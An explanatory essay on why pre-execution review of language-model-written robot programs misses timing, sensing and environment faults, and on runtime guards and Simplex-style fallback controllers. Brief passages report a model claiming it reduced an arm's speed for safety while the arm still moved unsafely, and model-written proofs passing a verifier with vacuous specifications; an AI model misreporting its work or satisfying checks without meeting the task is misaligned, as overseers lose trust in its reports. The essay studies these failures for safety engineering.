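# What pre-execution review of robot programs written by language models cannot catch

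## How language models program robots, and what a reviewer sees

To program a robot with a language model, a person types an instruction in ordinary language, the model writes code, usually in Python, and a computer connected to the robot runs it. A bad program can break the robot or hurt someone, so developers often check the code first. Pre-execution review means any check that ends before the robot moves. It can involve a person reading the code, a tool examining its text or structure without running it (static analysis), a prover deriving a guarantee about it, running it in a simulator, or a second model judging it. These checks find many faults but can't find all of them, because some failures depend on facts that are settled only while the robot moves, such as how long a computation takes or who steps into a corridor.

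In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), an experiment in which the AI company's staff programmed four-legged robots in a warehouse, one robot nearly ran into a table with people at it. Anthropic had randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude, the company's language model. Each team had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then with its own software, and finally without human steering. The members of the team without Claude were still trying to connect their computers to their robot when the other team's robot came towards them. The team with Claude had programmed its robot to move forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the table was less than five metres away. The event's organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything.

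Claude had largely written the control program, but Anthropic attributes the command to an "all-too-human error of arithmetic", so it would be unfair to count the incident as a fault in the model's code. The incident is a good first case because the whole error is in one multiplication, and a reviewer's chance of catching it depends on what they knew about the room.

### Code as robot policy

In robotics, a policy is the rule that determines what a robot does given what it senses. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed that a language model write this rule as a program. They gave the model a few instructions, each followed by the Python code that carries it out, and then a new instruction, and the model wrote the code for it. One of their programs, for the instruction to move right until an apple comes into view, is a two-line loop that sets the sideways velocity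 to 0.1 metres per second as long as the detector finds no apple.

A robot program written by a language model leaves most of the hard work to primitives, which are ready-made robot functions such as "grasp" or "go to this position". Perception primitives turn raw camera data into information such as an object's name and location. Control primitives move the robot. In *CaP-X* (2026), a framework for testing coding agents on robot arms, the control primitives include motion planners and solvers that work out which joint angles bring the hand to a given point. The model writes the conditions, loops and arithmetic that connect the calls to these primitives.

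The main reason to have a language model write a program, rather than control the robot directly, is that the model is too slow. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) put the rate needed to control a legged robot's joints at roughly 83 commands a second. The models they tested managed one every few seconds, and often one or two a minute when they reasoned first. A program written once can run at the speed the robot needs. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that a fixed program can also read the sensors and correct the robot's movements without another call to the model.

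Programs vary in how much they combine actions with feedback. *RUIBench* (2026), a comparison of interfaces through which coding agents operate robots, found that programs written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained 3.3 actions on average, and 54% of them observed the world again after acting. The median program from Codex, OpenAI's agent, was a single line. Writing programs raised Claude Code's success rate by 11 percentage points and Codex's by under 3, so programs seem to help most when they combine several actions with feedback. But feedback also makes a program harder to review before it runs, because the branches it takes depend on sensor data that nobody has yet.

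### A program and its loops

The short robot dog program below is invented, but its velocity command has the form given in *Velocity Control*, a page from the robot maker FFTAI's manual. The command sets forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate, and duration in seconds.

```python
def fetch_ball():
    stand_up()
    set_velocity(1.0, 0.0, 0.0, 5.0)    # forward, 1 m/s, 5 s
    sleep(5.0)
    ball = detect_object("ball")
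    while ball and ball.distance > 0.3:
        set_velocity(0.3, 0.0, ball.bearing, 0.2)
        sleep(0.1)
        ball = detect_object("ball")
    stop()
```

The third line is the command from Project Fetch. The robot then looks for the ball. While the ball is more than 30 centimetres away, the robot walks slowly towards it, turns according to the ball's detected direction, and looks again.

The program only specifies a velocity. A lower-level controller, which on walking robots is often a small neural network trained for the purpose, turns that velocity into coordinated joint movements. The controller runs in a second, faster loop, reading the sensors and issuing a new command at a fixed interval called the control period, which is about 12 milliseconds at the rate Berman and colleagues give. The single call in the third line therefore sets off some 400 rounds of sensing and correcting,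 none of which appears in the program's text.

The physical world closes both loops. The robot's movement changes what its camera sees and may nudge the ball, and the next command depends on where the ball has rolled. The two loops also depend on each other's timing. AgiBot's *5.1.2 Locomotion Control*, a document from another manufacturer, describes a controller that sets the velocity to zero if no new command arrives within 200 milliseconds. In the example, each command in the loop likewise lasts 0.2 seconds, and the program sleeps for half of that, which leaves the detector about 0.1 seconds to find the ball. On a busy processor the detector may need longer, and the robot then slows down between commands even though the program hasn't changed since it worked.

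### State, observation and assumption

The state is how the robot and its surroundings really are. The observation is what the sensors report, and it is all a program has access to. Berman and colleagues describe a run in which a language model was steering a real robot dog towards a table. The robot happened to face a glass door that reflected the table, and it charged at the glass until someone stopped it. The camera was working properly, but the observation included a table straight ahead that was not part of the state.

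Most programs use such reports without checking them. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, criticise this usual design, in which the program's inputs are the unchecked outputs of perception primitives. They add that errors compound because a long task is a chain of primitives. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds only about 82% of the time.

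A reviewer does not have even the program's observation, and relies instead on environment assumptions, which are conditions in the world that the verdict depends on. Examples are "the five metres ahead are clear" and "the floor is not wet", though reviewers seldom write down the second.

### What the reviewer has

The reviewer has the program's text, which is enough to catch many errors. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 static checks, which examine the code without executing it. They catch missing return values, possible divisions by zero, and outputs outside the permitted range, among other things. The check in *Code as Policies* was much cruder. It refused programs that import other code or call Python's functions for running arbitrary text as code, which protects the computer but not the robot's surroundings. *Code as Policies* acknowledges that "we cannot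 tell if a response will be correct a priori."

A reviewer can next consult the interface documents, which give the units, the meaning of a positive or negative sign, and what the robot does when a command expires. With these, the reviewer can work out that the third line of the example moves the robot about five metres.

Sometimes the reviewer has a map or a fuller description of the scene. The verifier in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) goes through a plan action by action. After each action, it updates a symbolic record of where the robot is, what it holds, where the objects are, which doors are open, and how far away the known persons are. It checks each record against safety conditions and rejects plans it cannot repair. But it derives each record from the previous one and the action's expected effect, so a person left out of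 the first record is missing from all the later ones. Li and colleagues make the same point about formal proof, whose guarantees hold only under the specification and system model that the prover used.

### What the reviewer lacks

No reviewer has the sensor readings that the program will receive when it runs. In the example, everything after the fourth line depends on what the detector returns, so the reviewer can only consider the possible results. The reviewer also does not know how busy the processor will be, or where people will stand when the robot sets off.

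If a robot program never consulted a sensor, a reviewer could trace its every command in advance. Berman and colleagues tested something close to this in simulation. They gave models a map of an L-shaped hallway and no camera, and asked for the complete sequence of walking commands at once. Without practice runs, the models generally struggled. On a longer course, the two models the paper singles out, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, failed every trial, even after twenty practice runs. These failures occurred in a simulation where nothing in the hallway moved. A robot needs sensor feedback to get around a real building, so a reviewer can't be certain in advance which commands it will execute.

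The command in the near-collision is valid code. It differs by only two numbers from an example in FFTAI's manual, which sets a speed of half a metre per second for three seconds. It passes a syntax checker and any speed limit set above a brisk walk. A reviewer who knows the room's dimensions calculates that one metre per second for five seconds covers five metres, sees that the table is closer than that, and rejects the program, even without counting the distance the robot needs to stop.

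Now suppose the reviewer's floor plan predates the table and shows open floor there. The reviewer does the same multiplication correctly and approves a program that sends a robot into a group of people. Reading the program more carefully would not help, because the error is in the floor plan. The reviewer might fairly object that the robot walks five metres without checking for obstacles, and ask for a check to be added. That would be an improvement, but the outcome would then depend on whether the sensor detects the table, which the reviewer cannot look up either.

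Wrong maps can cause crashes. *Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, tested whether models can fly a small drone through an office. Claude Fable 5 first had to reconstruct the rooms from video, and its errors carried over into navigation. It flew the real drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. A reviewer who checked the route against the model's map would have found a doorway there.

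### How far the models have come

This matters more because the programs increasingly work. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model could not complete the Project Fetch tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, the company ran a second phase without human programmers. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) plugged a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7 into the robot dog, typed one prompt, and otherwise only approved the model's commands and its moves from task to task. The model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. It wrote about a thousand lines of code over the whole exercise, and a person would probably take longer to read them carefully than the model took to write them.

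The model still failed to fetch the ball. It could bring the robot round behind the ball and line it up, but it controlled the pushes poorly. According to Ilie and colleagues, people are better at noticing that the ball has gone off course, relating the error to their last command, and adjusting the next one. The task can be programmed, since a colleague with more robotics experience managed it.

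Newer systems do better on narrower tasks. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), finished programs for real robot arms succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, including plugging in a charger and uncapping a bottle. Success rates are lower in broader tests. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on hard tasks with simulated robots. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's full state and restart at will. With only sensors and, by default, no second attempt, it solved 30% of the same tasks. The missing state explains only part of that gap. In controlled runs by Li and colleagues, giving the agent every object's exact state raised its success rate from 28% to 45%, and unlimited restarts raised it to 53%. Time pressure also lowers success. On 54 tasks that Wang and colleagues ran both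 ways, the agent solved 23 when the simulation paused during its reasoning and 17 when the simulation kept running.

Four classes of failure result from what a reviewer lacks. In a timing failure, a correct command comes too early or too late. In a sensing failure, the program acts on a sensor report that is wrong or that nobody foresaw. An approval that was correct when given can become stale, meaning that it is no longer correct when the robot acts because the surroundings have changed. Components that each passed review can also fail together, for instance when two programs send velocities to the same legs. Engineers disagree about the remedy. Some would focus on review, because a fault found before the program runs hurts nobody. Others accept that faulty programs will get through and want a runtime guard, a mechanism that monitors the moving robot and can change or replace its commands,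 for example by handing control to a simple, trusted controller that brakes. A third group favors stepwise checking, which verifies the next part of the program during the run, using freshly sensed facts, before that part executes.

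## The case for finding faults before the robot moves

If a reviewer finds a fault in a file, the program has to be rewritten. If the robot runs the program first, the same fault can break a gripper or injure a bystander. In Project Fetch, the last safeguard was a person who grabbed the robot. Review is also quick. The audit in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, which combines several of the methods below, took a median of 0.05 seconds per program, so a developer can check every draft, including those the model will discard.

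Reviewing a program before it runs can also cover more paths than physical trials. Each trial follows one path, and a program with ten independent yes-or-no conditions has 1,024. Some paths occur only when a gripper fails or a person stands in the wrong place, and nobody wants to stage those situations with a real arm. For a small program, a solver can analyze all the paths together.

Review can also give a model feedback that it can use to repair its code. When a robot drops a box, there could be several causes, but a checker can often identify the faulty line or the input that breaks a rule. *ROSTrans* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such feedback helps by giving models 108 tasks that required moving old code to the second version of ROS, the Robot Operating System, which programs on many robots use to exchange messages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 12 tasks at the first attempt.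 After three rounds of seeing the errors from running its code and repairing them, it had solved 53. All the code ran in isolated software containers, so no robot was at risk.

Review methods differ in how much of the world they take into account. Some examine only the program's code and can cover every input. Others simulate the robot's motion and expose more kinds of failure, but only in the situations someone chooses to simulate.

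### Reading the structure

Before Python runs a program, it turns the text into a syntax tree, in which every assignment, condition and function call is a node. A checker can search this tree for suspicious patterns. *From Language Models to Control Policies* does this with 174 programs that language models wrote for a simulated steel mill. The mill isn't a robot, but the programs have the form of a robot policy. They read measurements such as the slab's thickness and return the next command, which sets how far to press the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

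The 29 checks fall into eight categories. Besides the return values, divisions and output ranges already mentioned, they cover the program's overall structure, forbidden operations, use of the list of permitted commands, use of the measurements, and the control logic, such as whether the program ignores the slab's thickness. A pass shows that the program's text contains none of these patterns. None of the 174 programs had a finding that the audit classes as an error, though 45% contained a division with no guard against zero. Programs that performed better in the simulator had slightly more warnings because they were longer, so a developer who picked the program with the fewest warnings would not get the best one.

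A related technique, interval analysis, does the program's arithmetic on ranges instead of single values. If the thickness lies between 5 and 110 millimetres and the target between 5 and 15, the difference lies between −10 and 105. For 55% of the programs, the analysis could not confirm that the requested reduction stayed within bounds. The calculated range can be wider than the range of values the program produces, so this result isn't evidence of a fault.

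Structural alerts can nonetheless improve code. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran an analyser after each line that a model wrote. When it raised an alert, their software deleted the line and showed the model the alert. On a benchmark of ordinary Python tasks chosen to provoke alerts, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4% for the strongest of three models, which generated 1.7 times as much output in the process. On a benchmark with subtler weaknesses, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. Models also followed alerts that were wrong for the task. In 79 of 83 cases they removed a network setting that the specification required, although the prompt told them to put the task first. A crude speed rule in a robot checker could do similar damage,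 for instance by making an arm too slow to pick parts from a moving conveyor.

The share of faults that a structural check misses depends on the task, and in robot software it can be most of them. Of the 3,237 programs that Zhao and colleagues tested, 26.1% did not build, and 56.5% built but failed when they ran. One program was supposed to request a list of music albums and then the titles on each. The model's version used the new ROS functions correctly but made only one request, so it never received the titles.

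### Solving for a counterexample

A constraint solver can check a whole range of inputs at once. The steel-mill audit translates a program into formulas over ten input variables, adds the negation of a safety rule, and gives the result to Z3, a widely used solver. Any input that satisfies all the formulas is a counterexample, and the developer can run the program on it. If Z3 shows that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the permitted ranges.

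Z3 proved that none of the 174 programs ever presses the slab below its target thickness, exceeds the mill's limit for one pass, or requests a negative reduction. No amount of testing could prove this. The audit also ran each program on 207 test inputs, but they missed a flaw in the best program. At a thickness of 7.00 millimetres it requests a reduction of 2.0 millimetres, and at 7.05 it requests only 0.7, although a thicker slab should get at least as large a reduction. Random inputs easily miss such a narrow jump. Z3 could not find it either, because every program chose its reduction with array operations that the translator cannot handle.

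The proofs cover only mills whose limit per pass is between 20 and 50 millimetres. At a limit of 60, programs from one search crashed in five simulated runs. The rules also apply only to the commands, while the force depends on how the steel responds. Over 81 test cases, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times while satisfying all three rules. A robot arm can fail in the same way. A solver can prove that the commanded position is in range, but the load on the joints also depends on what the gripper is holding.

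With robots, the solver usually also needs a specification of the task. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes this specification as goals and constraints, based on the instruction and current observations, and then writes the program. The solver, Z3, identifies which parts of the program violate the specification. A pass shows only that the program and specification agree, so the check misses an error the model makes in both, such as wrongly assuming that a drawer is unlocked.

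Ahn and colleagues also tested an older design with solver checks but no way to gather missing observations. With complete information, it succeeded in 55% to 90% of trials, depending on the type of task. When they withheld more than half of the essential observations, success fell to between 0 and 35%. Programs without any solver check did about as badly, at 0 to 25%. Each condition had only ten randomised trials, so the small differences mean little, but the fall is large and occurs in all four types of task. The method that Ahn and colleagues propose does considerably better because it sends the robot to gather the missing observations, so the check is no longer finished before the robot moves.

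### Checking the order of actions

Many requirements on a robot concern the order or timing of its actions, such as opening a door before driving through it, or never entering a room while people are meeting there. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical way to check them. An engineer models the system as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A model checker then explores every possible execution of that model and either confirms the requirement or returns a sequence of steps that violates it. The check covers only what is in the model, so if a real door can jam and the modelled door cannot, it leaves out every execution in which the door jams.

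A looser approach uses a language model as the reviewer. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a model to translate a household task into temporal logic. The model then looks at each action in the plan alongside a few neighbouring ones and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or insert a missing action before it. For making tea, the paper's example formula requires that the robot eventually heats the water, eventually adds the tea and eventually serves it. A plan that serves the tea first and heats the water last satisfies that formula, so the knowledge of the proper order has to come from the language model.

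When Claude reviewed plans written by a very small model, ordering errors fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan. Without the translation into logic, they fell nearly as far, to 9.80. Missing actions barely changed, from 10.28 to 10.17 per plan, so the reviewer was much better at rearranging steps than at noticing absent ones. The measure exaggerates both the errors and the improvement because it compares each plan with a reference plan position by position, so one step omitted at the start puts every later step in the wrong place. Passing this review shows only that a language model found nothing more to change. Current models would probably find more, but their judgement still wouldn't prove that a plan is correct.

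### Running the program in a simulated world

Running a program in a simulator shows the reviewer consequences that appear nowhere in the program's text, but it doesn't cover every case. Manganaris and colleagues call the search for a violating case falsification. One violation is enough to show that the program is faulty, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out a fault.

Even a simulator without geometry can help find faults. In *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) represent a building as lists of rooms, objects, and people with their likely answers. Their RoboEval benchmark runs each program from several starting situations, records the sequence of actions and checks it against temporal rules. The sequence matters because a program can produce the right answer by luck. For example, a robot must visit every conference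 room before it reports how many lack markers. The 2023 models often failed when instructed to come back and report, because their programs never stored the robot's starting location.

Hu and colleagues used this simulator to filter programs before real runs. The simulator includes the rooms, but not where people are or what they will answer, so the researchers kept the rooms fixed, drew the rest at random, and simulated each program five times. If a program failed in any run, the model had to write a new one. Success rates rose for all five models, though some models never produced a program that would run for certain tasks, even with a hundred retries.

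*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) calculates the motion of a robot arm and passes the trace to five fixed functions, called critics. These check for collisions, high speed, excessive use of the workspace, fast thrusts in the direction of the gripper's fingers, and gaps between the arm's links that could trap a hand. Across three tasks, programs averaged 7.7 out of 10 when the critics checked the motion, and 6.3 when the model received the same rules in its prompt and reviewed its own code. The model's output would state that the speed had been reduced for safety, but the arm still moved unsafely.

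In a study with 18 people, participants who had the critics also produced programs that scored higher on two of three tasks (6.78 against 5.56 and 6.67 against 5.44). On the hardest task the difference was not statistically significant. But the critics calculated these scores. In work by Lunghi and colleagues, programs that had received an analyser's guidance improved in 12 of 12 comparisons when judged by the absence of alerts, but an independent judge of security found a significant improvement in only 2. Some of the gain in RoboCritics may likewise come from satisfying the critics' checks. Places where a hand could get trapped remained a problem with or without the critics, and the simulated objects came from a fixed file, so nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it.

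An industrial simulator includes far more detail. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connected a language model to RobotStudio, a simulator from the robot maker ABB that runs programs on a virtual copy of the robot's controller. One program picked up boxes with a suction cup and released them 40 millimetres above the height of a 100-millimetre box. It used the same release height for a 200-millimetre box, which put the release point 60 millimetres below the top of the box, and the box did not come off the cup. The structural checks found nothing because the program's structure was valid and the arm could reach every position. Once the simulation had exposed the failure, the fix was simply to raise the release point by 100 millimetres for the taller box.

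A second task, building a pyramid of 14 tall boxes, took more rounds. Two attempts failed because the arm could not reach some of the positions. The next attempt placed six boxes before a wrist joint went out of range. That fault would be hard to predict from reading the code because it depended on how the arm had turned during the earlier placements. The model fixed it too, by changing how the arm returned to its resting position.

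### What a proof leaves open

Simulation checks chosen cases and proof covers all cases of a certain kind, but both start from assumptions about the world. The structure of a proof makes this easy to see. Let P be the program, and let e be one complete course of events around the robot, including where people walk, how the floor grips and what the sensors report. Write A(e) if the environment assumptions hold in e, and S(P, e) if the robot stays safe when it runs P in e. A proof establishes:

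> For every e: if A(e), then S(P, e).

When the robot runs, one particular course of events, e*, takes place. To conclude that the robot is safe, S(P, e*), someone needs both the proof and the fact that its assumptions hold, A(e*). Analyzing the program P cannot establish A(e*), because A(e*) is about the building and the people in it.

Suppose the robot dog from Project Fetch is commanded to walk at one metre per second for five seconds. If its controller keeps the speed within 10% of that and it needs at most 30 centimetres to stop, it covers at most 5.5 metres before braking and comes to rest within 5.8. A prover can confirm that the robot hits nothing if the first 5.8 metres are clear and stay clear. This proof is valid even if there is a table four metres away, because it only assumes that the path is clear.

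The same reasoning gives a limit on the risk. If the proof is correct, the robot can be unsafe only in runs where an assumption fails, so:

> Pr(unsafe) ≤ Pr(at least one assumption fails).

If a safety proof rests on ten assumptions that each fail in one run out of a thousand, at most one run in a hundred can be unsafe. The proof is valuable because it replaces a vague worry about the code with a short list of things that can go wrong. But more work on a finished proof does not make its assumptions more likely to hold.

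Supporters of review can point out that a proof requires the engineer to write down the assumptions, so someone can check them, for example by measuring the 5.8 metres. The engineer can also ask for a program that relies on weaker assumptions. If the robot advances half a metre at a time and looks before each step, the proof no longer has to assume a long clear corridor. It only has to assume that the sensor is reliable and that nobody steps in front of the robot too late for it to stop, which is usually safer.

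### Three limits

Critics of review sometimes confuse three obstacles that have different remedies. The first is undecidability. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program in a general language such as Python, whether the program has a given property, if that property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks and some programs have it while others don't. A checker for all programs must therefore sometimes answer wrongly, decline to answer, or never finish.

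The theorem matters less than it seems to, because it is about all programs and a developer needs answers about only one. When the translator in the steel-mill audit cannot handle a piece of code, the audit gives no verdict on that rule and leaves it to testing. Developers can also restrict the language so that each program has a fixed maximum number of loop rounds and a finite set of possible values. A checker can then in principle go through every execution, though this may take too long in practice. For example, the loop in which the robot dog approaches the ball could stop after a hundred rounds without any loss. Robot programs written by language models are often short sequences of calls to primitives, so such restrictions would barely limit many of them.

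Another obstacle is that people forget to write requirements down. In one run, for example, the best steel-mill program had to roll a slab to 2 millimetres and got it to 5.400015. The largest reduction allowed at that point was 3.4 millimetres, 0.000015 too little to finish in one pass, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of half a millimetre. The simulated mill ignores requests below one millimetre, so the thickness stayed the same and the program repeated the request until the run ended. The program failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside its usual conditions.

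The stall was consistent with all three safety proofs, because an idle mill never presses a slab too thin. The 2-millimetre target lay outside the audited range, but a wider range would not have exposed the stall, since no rule required progress. Within the range, at a thickness of 7.05 millimetres, the program requests a pass of 0.7 millimetres, which is also too small for the mill to carry out. *From Language Models to Control Policies* gives a one-line remedy that requires the program to request at least one millimetre whenever at least that much remains and the mill allows a pass of that size.

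The remaining obstacle is that some facts, such as who will step into the corridor, do not exist when the program is reviewed, so a better checker or a more careful specification could not provide them. Schedulability analysis, which calculates in advance whether a computer's tasks will meet their deadlines, also has to assume limits on how long each task takes.

Only this obstacle is specific to programs that act in the world. Undecidability and forgotten requirements affect a program that sorts a list just as much, but its author can prove it correct for every possible list while assuming little beyond a working computer. For almost any robot movement, there is some course of events in which the movement hurts someone, so requiring a proof of safety for every course of events would rule out almost every program that moves the robot. Engineers therefore have to leave some possible events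 out of the proof, and the robot may then encounter one of them.

Web servers and robots both face unknown future inputs, but a web server can usually inspect a request and reject it before anything irreversible happens. A robot cannot do the same when someone leans into the path of its heavy, moving arm. Some software that controls no machinery has a similar problem. A trading program, for example, can place an order based on a price that has changed by the time the order arrives.

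### When a proof means little

A proof may not establish anything worth knowing, even within its assumptions. The statement "if A, then S" is true of every program when the assumption A can never hold, or when the property S is so weak that every program satisfies it. Either can happen without deliberate cheating when a language model has to get its code past a verifier.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined how often requirements are weak or absent in ordinary code. They reproduced an earlier system in which a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer uses an "ensures" clause to state what a function must achieve, and the verifier checks that the code achieves it. On one benchmark of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7%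 had no ensures clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined requirement.

Anyone who read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% proved to do the task" would be badly wrong, but these figures don't mean that 98% of the proofs were worthless. Even without an ensures clause, Dafny still checks that the program terminates, among other things. A clause can also state a meaningful requirement directly, without referring to a separate definition, and some of the remaining 3.4% may have done so. The example in the model's prompt had no ensures clause either, so the model didn't invent the practice of leaving it out.

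Requiring a clause that refers to a definition helps only in part, because the definition may be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the only requirement is that the result must not be negative, a function that always returns zero passes. Their system enforces the reference to a definition, but 11.5% of its fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Weak requirements probably caused many of these failures, though errors in translating the code or in the tests could account for others.

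Verifiers can also be wrong. An early version of the steel-mill audit reported proofs for 63 programs that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, including the best program, which breaks this rule. The translator had kept a variable's old value when it could not translate an assignment, so Z3 checked a program that always requested a reduction of zero. The check for another rule compared a formula with itself and therefore passed for all 174 programs. After the correction, the tool could prove that rule for 98.

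Each of these defects can be caught before the robot moves. Checking for a clause that refers to a definition takes less than ten milliseconds. A stricter test, which Vempaty and colleagues take from earlier work, turns the requirement into a small program and tries it on right and wrong answers. A requirement that accepts zero as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 fails this test. Of 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, only 535 passed a set of four checks that includes this one. So many failures are a good reason to add the test to any review that relies on specifications written by a model.

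Simulators can improve as well. Zhou and colleagues read the size of each box from the simulated scene, so the model no longer had to guess it, and the pyramid of shorter boxes succeeded on the first attempt. Kim and colleagues suggest critics that compare the simulated scene with sensor readings. Better specifications reduce the number of forgotten requirements, and richer simulators let the review cover more of the physics. A simulator can also test a program against many possible outcomes, though it cannot determine which one will occur.

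The more simulated situations a program passes, the more confidence the result gives. A program that fails in one out of five random situations still has a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of passing five independent runs, the number that Hu and colleagues used. If a program passes a hundred, a failure rate of 3% or more is unlikely, since a program that unreliable would pass them all less than 5% of the time. Running thousands of simulations is practical. But the calculation applies only to situations that the simulator generates. If its designer never thought of a ladder left in the corridor, a thousand successful runs provide no evidence that the program can handle one.

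## The case for a trusted controller that can override the program

A runtime guard can stop a robot in front of a ladder that nobody thought to simulate, provided a sensor detects the ladder in time. People who favour such guards treat the generated program as untrusted, however many checks it has passed, and put the guard, a small, verified mechanism, between the program and the motors. The program may issue any command, but the robot carries it out only if the guard could still keep the robot safe afterwards.

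Some fighter aircraft already have a controller of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

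That system repeatedly predicts where one fixed recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft, and starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain. It contains no model of the pilot, so it would have done the same if faulty software had caused the dive.

### Why the program can stay untrusted

A language model writes a new program for each instruction, and each program needs its own review. A guard needs only one proof, which covers the guard itself, the brakes and the sensors, and holds until engineers change any of them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. The thousand lines that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for the robot dog could run under the same guard as the ten-line program that fetches a ball.

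A guard also receives sensor readings that a reviewer lacks. A proof made in advance for the robot dog had to assume that the first 5.8 metres were clear and would stay clear. A guard with a range sensor measures the free distance many times a second, so an outdated floor plan does no harm. The guard's task is also simpler than the program's. To avoid a table, it needs only the distance to the table, the robot's speed and a way to brake, while a program that fetches a ball has to recognise the ball, plan a route and control the pushes.

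One guard can cover faults with different causes. In Project Fetch a person made a multiplication error, and in Project Pilot a model mistook a wall for a doorway. In both cases the machine was heading for an obstacle that a range sensor could have detected.

*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tests this division of labour on teams of robots directed by a language model. Even when the model could look up which skills each robot had, 23–29% of its instructions were still unsafe. When the researchers injected eight faults in a simulator without enforcement, all eight got through and six moved a robot. A deterministic program that checked each instruction immediately before execution refused all eight. Eight chosen faults are a small sample, and the result provides little evidence about violations that the checking program has no rule for.

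*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes a similar division. Large models would assist with perception and planning, and a verified safe controller underneath would take over when a monitor detects danger. One reason it gives is that even a proven property of a model provides practical assurance only if someone connects it to the requirements of the whole machine.

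A guard enforces only the limits that somebody gave it. A program that makes a robot fetch the wrong bottle or walk in circles breaks no rule about collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guard should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Supporters of a guard can accept this and still argue that, with one in place, review has the job of making programs useful, and a faulty program that slips through wastes time instead of injuring someone.

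### Three parts and a switch

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 so that engineers could try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has three parts, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, describes under slightly different names. The main controller does the job and may contain any number of bugs. The fallback controller does something simple that engineers have verified, such as braking. The decision module, also verified, monitors the robot's state and selects which controller drives the motors.

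On the robot dog, the generated program takes the place of the main controller, and the fallback sets the commanded velocity to zero. But the walking controller still has to carry out that command by bringing the robot to a stable stop, so either the walking controller must be trusted too or the fallback needs its own way of stopping the legs. Treating only the generated program as untrusted therefore means trusting the rest of the software slightly too much.

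The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the program. If it did so as soon as the danger had passed, the program might cause the same danger again, and the robot would keep switching between the two controllers. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), a safety controller based on a physical model backs up a controller that is still learning to walk. The safety controller must also bring the robot back to a region where learning can resume, because otherwise it would keep control and the learning controller would never improve.

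Some designs have several fallbacks. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) switch between fallbacks on a mobile robot, which gives the main controller more room to operate. Their architecture kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when they used a main controller trained by imitation.

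### Recoverable states

A state is allowed if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. This test is too weak for a moving machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but it cannot brake in time to avoid the wall.

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller could take over there and keep the robot in allowed states from then on. For a robot that moves at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d* and brakes at a constant rate *b*, the braking distance is *v*²/2*b*, so the state is recoverable if:

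> v² / 2b ≤ d

If its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, a robot one metre from the wall can recover from speeds of up to 2 metres per second. At 25 centimetres, the limit is 1 metre per second. Whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback as well as the robot, and better brakes make more states recoverable.

The decision module checks the state only once per control period. If it switched when the robot had already left the recoverable states, it would switch too late. So it has to look one period ahead:

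> Switch to the fallback controller unless every state that the robot could reach before the next check is recoverable.

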